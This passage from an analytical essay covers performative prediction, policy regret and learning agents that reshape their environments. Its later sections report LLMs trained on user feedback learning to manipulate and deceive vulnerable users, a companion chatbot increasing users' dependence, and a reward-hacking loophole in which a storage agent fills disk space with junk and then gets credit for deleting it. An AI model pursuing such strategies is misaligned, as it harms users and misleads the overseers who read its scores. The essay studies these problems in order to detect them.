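Low-regret algorithms may need thousands of deployments, and each one can be costly. A large social media company might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), shows how to find a nearly stable mixture with about d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the allowed gap from stability.

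With one parameter, the method resembles a binary search. Suppose the price is 12 − 1.5q and the seller can bring between 0 and 12 crates. At 6 crates the price is 3. The seller would bring fewer crates at that price, so rules out everything above 6. At 3 crates the price is 7.5, and the seller would bring more. The seller then tries 4.5, 5.25 and 4.875, which is close to 4.8. With more parameters, each deployment also rules out part of the remaining space, and at the end the developers calculate how often to use each model they tried.

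Ignoring constant factors, a model with 20 parameters would need about 92 deployments to reduce the gap to 0.01 and about 184 to reduce it to 0.0001. An algorithm whose gap shrinks as 1/√T would need 10,000 times as many deployments to reach 0.0001 as to reach 0.01. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when ε is at most 1/d, no method can do much better than theirs for every distribution map.

This result still requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give a problem with a non-convex loss in which no mixture is even close to stable. The formula would also require more than a billion deployments for a model with a billion parameters.

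If the original condition εβ/κ ≤ 1 holds, averaging the model parameters over the mixture that this method finds gives a single model that is just as close to stable. The developer therefore needs the mixture only when the data respond strongly to the deployed model.

### What repeated retraining converges to

Converging is of little use if the result mostly reflects the model's own influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies cases where the average outcome is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction:

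average outcome = s + b × prediction

Here s is the stable signal and b is the strength of the feedback. In the seller example, the outcome is the price. The seller brings a number of crates equal to the predicted price, so s is 12 and b is −1/2.

Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to find b. The seller's quantities in the first three weeks were 12, 6 and 9, so they changed by −6 and then by +3, and the ratio of the second change to the first gives b = −1/2. The seller now knows the price rule and can work out the stable quantity, 8, without waiting for the quantities to converge, as well as the best quantity, 6. But if outside demand falls in the second week and the price at 6 crates is 8 instead of 9, the changes are −6 and +2, and the seller will estimate b as −1/3.

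To control strong feedback, Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared error. Each retraining then gives

new prediction = (s + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ)

This converges whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ. In the market with the price 12 − 1.5q, a penalty of δ = 1 makes the seller settle at 3.4 crates, with a profit of 17.6. Without the penalty, the stable quantity of 4.8 crates would earn 11.5, and the highest possible profit is 18. The penalty raises profit here because it makes the seller bring fewer crates, which partly corrects for the seller ignoring the effect of quantity on price. If the price rose with the quantity, the penalty would move the seller away from the most profitable quantity.

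Hardt is mainly interested in feedback that reinforces predictions. Suppose a video's watch time is 10% its quality and 90% its predicted watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Video A has a quality of 3 and video B a quality of 1, but the first model predicts 1 for A and 3 for B. After seven retrainings the model ranks A above B, and its predictions eventually approach 3 and 1.

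With stronger feedback (b = 2), the early mistake grows without limit. A penalty of δ = 2 makes the predictions settle at 0.3 and 0.1, which are far below the actual watch times but rank the videos correctly. Hardt proves that, however strong the feedback, retraining with a large enough penalty recovers the stable signal up to a common scale.

The correct ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose quality adds 0.3 to A's watch time and 0.1 to B's, but the feedback strength b is 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, perhaps because promotion helps B more. The stable predictions are then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for A and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for B, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt gives the formula for unequal feedback and notes that the result need not be proportional to the stable signal. The theory also requires every kind of video to keep appearing in the data. This condition fails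 if the platform stops showing some kinds.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from their predecessors. If every new training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the model's difference from the human text shrinks by 10% per round, so it halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new text in the same proportions, halving the difference takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they leave out the sampling errors that can build up when models train on their own output. Keeping old data limits that build-up but makes early mistakes much slower to correct.

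## Planning for how the world will respond

Retraining adjusts a strategy to changes that have already happened. The seller who retrained on last week's price settled at 8 crates a week, although 6 would have earned more. An agent can instead choose actions based on the changes they will cause. A seller who knows that each extra crate lowers the price can bring 6 from the first week.

An agent that tracks changes it did not cause loses performance only because it adapts late. If the environment reacts to the agent, tracking can lead to a poor outcome and keep the agent there, and a common measure of learning will not reveal the problem.

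### External regret and policy regret

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting in any single round, whatever the other player does.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. If the agent always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

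External regret compares this total with what the best fixed choice would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. The opponent cooperated once and defected 99 times. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned 3, so always defecting was the best fixed choice and the agent's external regret is zero.

Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have responded. If the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 300. Its policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

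Let u_t(a₁, …, a_t) be the payoff in round t, which can depend on all the agent's moves so far. Then

external regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

policy regret = max over a of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

External regret and policy regret differ only in the first sum, where external regret changes only the agent's current move and policy regret changes its earlier moves too.

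| Agent's strategy | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Cooperate 99 times, then defect | 302 | 198 | −2 |

The last row's policy regret is negative because the comparison here is only with constant choices, and a plan that switches can beat all of them. The running robot's policy regret is 166, the extra it would have earned over 100 days by always walking, but the best schedule would have earned it 188 more.

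Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret loses most of its meaning when the opponent adapts. External regret compares the agent's results with those of an impossible case, in which the agent plays different moves but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. An agent can therefore lower its external regret by making every option equally bad. For example, a storage agent that crashes the whole network each night has no external regret the next day, because no other strategy would have freed any space on the crashed network.

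The choice of measure affects what learning agents end up doing. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma keep their external regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection. With the paper's payoffs, each player then gets 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players would get 0.6 each. The tit-for-tat players have high external regret because each could have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless.

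It might seem that an agent should simply keep both kinds of regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that this is sometimes impossible. In their example, the payoff depends on the agent's last two moves:

- If they were the same, repeating that move pays 1/2 and changing it pays 1.
- If they were different, every move pays 0.

An agent that makes the same move for 100 rounds earns about 50, as much as any plan with low policy regret can earn. Its external regret is also about 50, because a different move would have earned 1 in each round. An agent that changes its move every round earns almost nothing, but it has almost no external regret because no other move would have earned anything either.

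Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also prove that two ordinary learners can avoid this conflict. If both use algorithms with low external regret, and changing the other player's last m moves barely affects what either algorithm does next, both will have low policy regret too. Two standard algorithms meet this condition, but tit-for-tat does not, because changing the other player's last move reverses its next one. The guarantee covers only responses to the last m rounds, so it does not account for what an agent could gain by gradually changing a slow learner's behaviour.

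### Opponents that never forget

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues (2012) prove that for any learner, some adaptive opponent makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proof uses an opponent that remembers only the first move. Suppose an agent has two options. It must start with one of them at least half the time. If it starts with that option, the opponent makes it lose 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds the agent loses at least about 500 on average, while it would have lost nothing by always choosing the other option. Its external regret is zero, because after the first round both options always lead to the same loss.

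Experimenting can't help here, because the agent makes its first move only once. An email provider that permanently blocks a sender after one suspicious batch of messages poses a similar problem. A new sender could still do well by finding out how the provider has treated other senders. The theorem rules out a guarantee for learners that rely only on their own experience, so when an action might provoke a permanent response, outside knowledge is more useful than trying the action to see what happens.

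### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent's response depends only on the agent's current move and its last m moves. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm that has low external regret:

1. Divide the rounds into blocks that are longer than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose an option.
3. Use that option in every round of the block.
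4. At the end, give the algorithm the average result as if it came from a single round.

Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move. The table shows the agent's average payoff per round in the prisoner's dilemma for blocks of one and ten rounds.

| Choice for this block | Block length | Average after a cooperating block | Average after a defecting block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 3 | 0 |
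| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 10 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Defect | 10 | 1.4 | 1 |

Defection looks better in both columns with one-round blocks, but cooperation looks better with ten-round blocks, because only the first round of each block still reflects the agent's previous choice. If the agent knows that the opponent remembers m rounds, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average. Here m is 1, so cooperation would always score exactly 3 and defection exactly 1.

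Longer blocks also have a cost, because the algorithm learns only once per block. Suppose losses are between 0 and 1 and the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most √J. With blocks of length τ, the policy regret over T rounds is then at most

√(Tτ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the cost of learning less often. The second is the cost of up to m misleading rounds at the start of each block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. For a million rounds and a memory of one move:

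| Block length | Cost of learning less often | Cost of misleading rounds | Total limit on policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 100,000 | 103,172 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 | 33,623 |

The best block length grows as the cube root of the number of rounds, T, and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). With a thousand times as many rounds, regret is about a hundred times as large, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The agent doesn't need to know the memory length m, since the blocks eventually become longer than any fixed m, but the guarantee applies only once they are.

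The result also covers hybrid change, because payoffs may change for outside reasons as well as in response to the agent. The best constant choice is then a weak standard. Arora and colleagues extend the method to compare the agent with plans that switch up to s times. Each switch adds at most about one block's worth of loss.

Their 2012 paper left open whether a better algorithm could achieve lower regret than T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that none can, apart from logarithmic factors, if the agent sees only the result of the option it chose. An opponent can force this rate even if it responds to the agent's past choices only by imposing a fixed penalty for each switch. An agent that also sees the results the other options would have given can reduce its regret against switching penalties to order √T. But Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir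 (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that other opponents with bounded memory can still force T^(2/3) on such an agent. The agent doesn't see what this round's results would have been if it had chosen differently in earlier rounds.

### How long to wait before judging a strategy

The practical rule is to judge a strategy only after keeping it in place long enough to see how the environment responds, and to leave the first part of the trial out of the score.

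Suppose a shop makes a profit of 100 a week. A price cut raises the profit to 130 for three weeks, until a competitor matches the cut and the profit falls to 80. A one-week trial would show a gain of 30 a week. An eight-week trial would show an average profit of 98.75, which is hard to distinguish from 100. If the shop ignores the first three weeks, it gets the correct long-run figure of 80.

The shop may not know in advance how long the response will take, but it can compare results from the middle of a trial with those from the end. If results are still moving in one direction, the trial is too short. Steady results suggest that the trial is long enough but don't prove it, because a competitor might respond only after a quarterly review. Longer trials limit how many strategies the shop can try, since only six eight-week trials fit into a year.

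An opponent with a short memory can still respond to a single move forever. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma remembers only the previous round and cooperates only if both players cooperated in it. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, then keeps defecting because of its own previous defection. An agent that tried defection for one block would therefore lose the opponent's cooperation permanently. Liu and colleagues show that this problem can make low regret impossible even with a memory of one round. The block method's guarantee doesn't apply here, because the opponent's response depends on a move that the agent may have made hundreds of rounds earlier.

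Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the probability of any move after one history must be between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is below 1. With γ = 1/2 and nine shared rounds, the relative difference is at most about 0.1%.

Their measure is stricter than ordinary policy regret because it compares the agent with strategies that respond to the opponent and change over time. They prove that an agent cannot do well by this measure unless the comparison strategies change slowly and both those strategies and the opponents have imperfect recall.

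Their algorithms require stricter conditions. One algorithm, which considers changing the agent's strategy in a single round at a time, requires γ to be at most 1/8 with two players. An opponent that cooperates half the time after one history must then cooperate at least 44% of the time after any other. That excludes tit-for-tat and most opponents whose reactions an agent would need to worry about. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions, but the opponents must change their strategies slowly and play every move with at least some minimum probability.

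### Opponents that respond to a whole policy

In many applications, opponents respond to an agent's policy rather than to single moves. For example, citizens may move elsewhere in response to a government's tax policy. This can be represented as a Markov game, in which both players' actions affect the rewards and the next state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a setting where the agent picks a policy for each episode, and the opponent chooses its own policy knowing the agent's current and recent ones.

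Even with bounded memory, the number of episodes needed for learning can grow exponentially with the length of an episode if the opponent's way of responding can change between episodes. This is true even if the opponent ignores the agent completely.

Even if the opponent responds in a fixed way, it could react completely differently to two nearly identical policies. The agent would then have to try every policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 2^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^30.

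Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition called consistency. If two of the agent's policies choose the same action in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. In the example, the agent then has to learn the opponent's response to only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations of step, state and action. Their algorithms have policy regret that grows roughly as √T. This is slower than the T^(2/3) limit because the opponent's rule stays fixed, while the proofs of that limit use losses that also drift over time. When the opponent remembers earlier policies, the agent runs each new policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data.

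Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for an opponent pursuing its own interests. This seems doubtful, because an opponent's best action now can depend on what the agent will do later. Suppose a rival is deciding whether to enter a market in January, and two policies set the same January price. If only one of them includes a price war in June, a sensible rival might stay out under that policy and enter under the other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also allow small departures from consistency, but the resulting loss per episode does not shrink with experience. Their algorithms would also be slow because they search through every policy the agent could use.

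Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, replaces consistency with a smoothness condition, and neither player needs to see the full state. Small changes in the agent's policy, as they appear to the opponent, may cause only small changes in its response. The agent's observations over a few steps must also be informative enough to distinguish different rules for how the world works. The algorithm proceeds in stages:

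1. Find all the models of the world and the opponent that fit the data almost as well as the best one.
2. Choose the policy with the highest predicted value under any of these models.
3. Run it for m − 1 episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent has time to respond.
4. Keep running it for up to 2 episodes in the first stage, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
5. After each of these episodes, check whether the data contradict the model that made the policy look best. If they do, end the stage early.
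6. Add the new data to the old and return to step 1.

The early stop matters because step 2 is designed to favour optimistic models. By the tenth stage, a policy chosen because of a mistaken prediction could run for 1,024 episodes. Arora shows that without the early stop, a single poor choice can last for a fixed fraction of all episodes.

The algorithm's policy regret grows roughly as √T, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even against an opponent that never adapts. A version of the result covers opponents whose memory fades geometrically instead of ending after m episodes. The proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, so an agent whose models leave out an important reaction gets no guarantee, however long it waits.

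The last two steps would be useful even to developers who can't run the full algorithm. Before deploying a strategy, they can write down the response they expect, such as "the competitor will not match this price within eight weeks". If the competitor matches it in the third week, the developers can end the trial early.

### Learning to plan ahead from one lifetime

The results on policy regret concern repeated choices and repeated episodes. An agent may instead have one continuous life in which each action affects where it can go next. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Foraging*, extend prospective learning to this case. Their agent chooses a rule h that maps its current position and the time to its next position. The aim is to maximise

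𝔼[ Σ_{s>t} w(s − t) · y_{s+1}(x_{s+1}) | data up to t ]

Here x_{s+1} is the position that the rule leads to, y_{s+1}(x) is the reward at position x at that time, and w gives the weights on future times, as in prospective risk. It can therefore be worth walking towards a distant reward before it appears.

The agent can't calculate this average, because it doesn't know how likely each future is and sees only the reward at its own position. It learns from the past instead:

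1. For the first 200 steps, it moves almost at random and records each position, time and reward.
2. It trains one model to predict the immediate reward at each position and time.
3. It trains a second model to predict the weighted total of later rewards, using the rewards that followed each past step.
4. To choose a move, it looks a few steps ahead with the first model and uses the second to estimate what would come after that.
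5. It moves to the position with the highest predicted total, records the result and retrains both models on all its data.

Bai and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this approach eventually does as well as the best possible rule, under two assumptions. The first is that the set of rules available to the agent expands over time to include rules arbitrarily close to the best. The second is that past rewards become an accurate guide to future rewards for all the available rules at once.

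The second assumption is the harder one to satisfy. It is plausible for a repeating cycle, where a long enough record covers every phase many times. It is much less plausible for a robot that is wearing out its motors, because results with fresh motors never become an accurate guide to results with worn ones. The theorem also gives no general estimate of how much experience the agent needs.

In the experiment on the seven-cell track, the agent took 200 random steps and reached the best possible performance about 20 steps later. A version that kept exploring at random needed about four times as much data. The agent also performed worse when it used only one of its two models. The method still worked when a neural network replaced the decision trees in the models, but learning was at least four times slower.

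Some of the new agent's large advantage over standard reinforcement learning may come from how Bai and colleagues set up the comparison. One of the standard algorithms, PPO, updated its policy only every 512 steps, so it could not have learned anything in the 220 steps that the new agent needed. The printed formula for another, fitted Q-iteration, combines the agent's next position with the current time instead of the next time. If the code does the same, it would slow learning in a task that depends on timing. The more convincing result is that all three standard algorithms failed without the time as an input, which these details don't explain.

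The agent could not alter the rewards, which faded at the same rate whether or not it collected them. Bai and colleagues introduce foraging as a problem in which resources run out, but their experiment tests only whether an agent can anticipate outside change, not the effects of its own actions. They acknowledge that the environment is simple, with deterministic movement and periodic rewards.

An earlier simulation by De Silva and colleagues has a similar limitation. In a variant of their example with a flipping value, the chance of a flip could depend on the learner's prediction. But they set the same chance for both predictions, so the learner's prediction didn't affect what happened next.

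A better test would use patches that refill more slowly the more the agent takes from them. The agent would probably also need different inputs. In the storage example, the agent can tell how full the caches are from the number of days since it last cleared them, but not from the date alone. Similarly, an agent that knows only its position and the time can't tell a patch it has just emptied from one it has left alone.

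## Strategies that last because the agent changes the world

An agent that can anticipate how its environment will respond can use that response to keep its strategy working. Suppose two storage agents each gain space on 90% of days, so both strategies have a temporal robustness of 0.9. One agent compresses log files, which grow whatever it does. The other changes a setting so that every program on the network writes more temporary files, and it deletes those files each night. The second strategy keeps working because the agent caused the programs to write more files for it to delete.

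The formula gives both the same score because it averages over future states regardless of what caused them. Prospective risk does not account for the cause either. Policy regret even rewards an agent for provoking a favourable response.

Changing the world isn't a fault in itself. A fishing fleet that limits its catch also creates the conditions that let it keep fishing. A developer therefore needs to know how much of a strategy's success comes from changes the strategy itself caused, and whether anyone wanted those changes.

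### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, split performative risk, a model's average loss on the data it produces, into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data, which the paper calls steering.

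The fruit seller's gain from moving from 8 crates to the performatively optimal 6 comes entirely from steering. At the current price of 8, the seller would make a profit of 30 from 6 crates, 2 less than from 8. But the smaller supply raises the price to 9, which adds 6. The seller gains 4 overall, and buyers pay a higher price for less fruit.

The size of the steering effect depends on the baseline. In a market without the seller, the price is 12, and 6 crates sold at that price would earn 54. Against that baseline, steering costs the seller 18. The environment without the strategy is the natural baseline for testing whether the strategy has reshaped its environment.

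For a firm that wants accurate predictions, steering can mean making people easier to predict, as *Performative Power* (2022) points out.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early study of this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own inputs. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict.

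The incentive to change the audience may exist without affecting what the recommender learns. If training treats each click separately, the recommender gets no signal about how today's article affects tomorrow's audience. Krueger and colleagues call this a hidden incentive. They showed that changing the training procedure can reveal it, even if the score stays the same.

They built two "unit tests", which are environments so simple that a learner should pursue the incentive if its training reveals it.

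In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answers give an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25.

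The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. The designers set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes by defecting. Cooperating is a failure because it means training has made the agent respond to later effects that the designers meant it to ignore.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, so they scored well and were more likely to survive, without any learner having to plan ahead. Failures were more common when populations were large and copying was frequent.

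Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs without any copying. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) and for defecting after defecting (−1/2). This made cooperation look better for the current reward than it was. These failures happened only from a special starting point; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

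Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that user type's interest in similar articles, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience was typically a single type of user. When learners were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra drift only above 60%.

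Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. The simulation is evidence that a training procedure can increase drift, but not of how much drift real recommenders cause.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves conditions for the next learner to arrive, so it gains no advantage when the training procedure compares their scores. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to near the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. It did not noticeably reduce drift in the news simulation. The copies developed different audiences, so the best recommendations in one could be wrong in another.

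### Evidence from recommenders and chatbots

Language models can learn to influence the people who score them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

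Experiments have tested how far an AI system can change what its users want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

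At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who had used the relationship-seeking versions felt more distress when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.83 points higher. The researchers found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

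Demand for the product therefore rose while its appeal faded, as one would expect of a strategy that lasts by changing its users. The evidence on demand is only what people said they intended to do. Kirk and colleagues also set the chatbot's behaviour themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce this strategy. They note, though, that developers often train models on preferences from single conversations, where relationship-seeking is most appealing.

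Covert persuasion on a political topic had much less effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

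The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A companion chatbot doesn't face this obstacle, because every conversation can affect how much the user wants another. The small political effect is therefore weak evidence that AI systems can't increase demand for themselves.

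A system can also alter its own training data without changing anyone's tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 am, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. In a randomised experiment, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

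Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign produced data on how much these users liked such videos, so the recommender then showed them more. If so, the recommender was learning users' tastes rather than steering them, although this defeated the purpose of the campaign. It is hard to tell from viewing records alone whether the users already liked these videos or came to like them because of the campaign.

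Language models may have a similar effect on the text they later learn from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of users who learn from an AI that also learns from them. Each user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user already believed. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

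where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. With 100 users, it is enough for both weights to be above 0.1. The formula makes lock-in look almost inevitable in a large population, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

Researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages in real conversations after new GPT versions were released. In some cases diversity also rose over time. The users or their tasks may have changed around the same dates, so the drops are weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a randomised experiment would be.

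### When the influence is wanted

Some predictions are useful because they change what happens. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. The warning is meant to make the prediction false by getting the driver to brake.

School forecasts can work in the same way. Kehrenberg and colleagues take an example from Kim and Perdomo (2022), *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, in which schools give extra help to students who seem unlikely to graduate. The schools want the forecast to change the outcome, so accuracy is a poor measure of the forecast.

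Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 30%. One student has a 10% chance without help and a 50% chance with it.

| Forecast | Does the student get help? | Actual chance of graduating | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 50% | 0.41 |
| 30% | No | 10% | 0.13 |

Developers who chose the model only for its accuracy after deployment would prefer the forecast that leaves the student without help. A loss that counts failures to graduate would favour the other forecast. Kim and Perdomo point out that a loss function can reward accurate predictions or good outcomes, and that standard performative prediction requires developers to choose one loss before training.

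Krueger and colleagues use a system's purpose to decide whether its changes to the environment are acceptable. A collision warning is meant to prevent collisions, while a news recommender is meant to predict the interests its readers already have. This test works well when people can state the purpose without referring to anything the system might change.

It is harder to apply when the purpose is to give people what they want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a system that gradually shifts users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing to serve those preferences, and calls this "preference laundering". Asking users afterwards if they are satisfied would not reveal the problem. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, for example, the increased demand for companionship could look like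 success.

Preventing all changes in preferences would be a mistake too, because good arguments also change people's minds. Krueger and colleagues therefore prefer a system with no incentive to change preferences over one with an incentive to keep them fixed. This seems right for a news recommender, but a system that makes forecasts for schools needs an incentive to change outcomes.

### Does selection by survival prevent reward hacking?

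Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. Dodgson and colleagues say that their self-training method, which keeps only behaviour that gains storage space, makes "proxy optimisation impossible". They argue that strategies that exploit the reward without helping the agent persist will die out, because they use up the resource that future training depends on.

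Part of this argument is sound, because code gains no space just by looking convincing, and the agent has no model judge to mislead. But selection for survival doesn't favour strategies that suit the existing world over strategies that change the world to suit them.

The way the method counts gains also leaves a loophole. If free space falls during a run, the method discards that run but doesn't subtract the loss from later gains. An agent could therefore fill storage in one run and get credit for emptying it in the next:

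| Run | Free space afterwards, starting from 100 GB | Change | Kept for training? | Gain above the previous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 20 GB of junk | 80 GB | −20 GB | No | 0 |
| Delete the junk | 100 GB | +20 GB | Yes | 0 |
| Write 20 GB of junk | 80 GB | −20 GB | No | 0 |
| Delete the junk | 100 GB | +20 GB | Yes | 0 |
| Compress old files | 105 GB | +5 GB | Yes | 5 GB |

This is an argument about the rule, and Dodgson and colleagues report no agent that behaved this way. The method discards runs that write junk before they end, but a single run could delete the old junk and schedule a program to write more afterwards. If the software measures free space only at the start and end of each run, it would keep this run and train later versions on both steps.

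Crediting only gains above the previous maximum, as in the last column, would prevent this. But it would also deny credit to an agent that repeatedly compresses logs written by other programs, because free space might never reach a new maximum. A better rule would measure how much more free space the system has than an identical one started without the agent, and give credit only when that difference reaches a new maximum. The agent would then get credit for compressing the logs but not for deleting junk it had caused.

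Free space would still be a proxy, because deleting a hospital's only backup frees as much space as deleting the same amount of junk. Free space was also a proxy for the agent's survival, because the developers decided which versions to train and run. Katalin's version 12 freed about half as much space as version 11, but the team still trained and ran version 13.

### Checking what keeps a strategy working

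Two further measurements would separate the agents that compress logs and delete temporary files:

| Measure | Compressing logs | Deleting temporary files |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a gain, on the agent's own machines | 90% | 90% |
| Days with a gain, on machines where the agent has never run | 90% | 20% |
| Free space after a month, compared with machines that never had the agent | 12 GB more | 3 GB less |

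For the second row, the developers run the code that compresses or deletes files, without the code that changes the setting. The fall from 90% to 20% means that deletion depends on a change the agent made. The strategy is bad because, judged by free space, the network would be better off without the deleting agent. Depending on the agent's own change wouldn't be enough to make it bad, since a farmer's harvesting would also fail in a field that nobody had planted.

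Developers can get the comparison machines by withholding the strategy from some machines, chosen at random, from the start, because switching it off later may not restore the original conditions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

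One reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these activists after it was switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in how easily their views changed. But a developer who tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off could have wrongly concluded that it had never influenced anyone.

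Measurements of the environment should cover whatever the strategy might change, and at least some of them should not depend on users' approval. For a companion chatbot, they should include users' health and how much time users spend with other people, as well as their demand for more conversations. For the school, they should include how many students graduate, as well as the accuracy of the forecasts.

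Averages can hide harm to a small group. If manipulation raises positive feedback from 50% to 100% among 2% of users, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point. Developers would have to examine vulnerable users' results separately to detect the manipulation.
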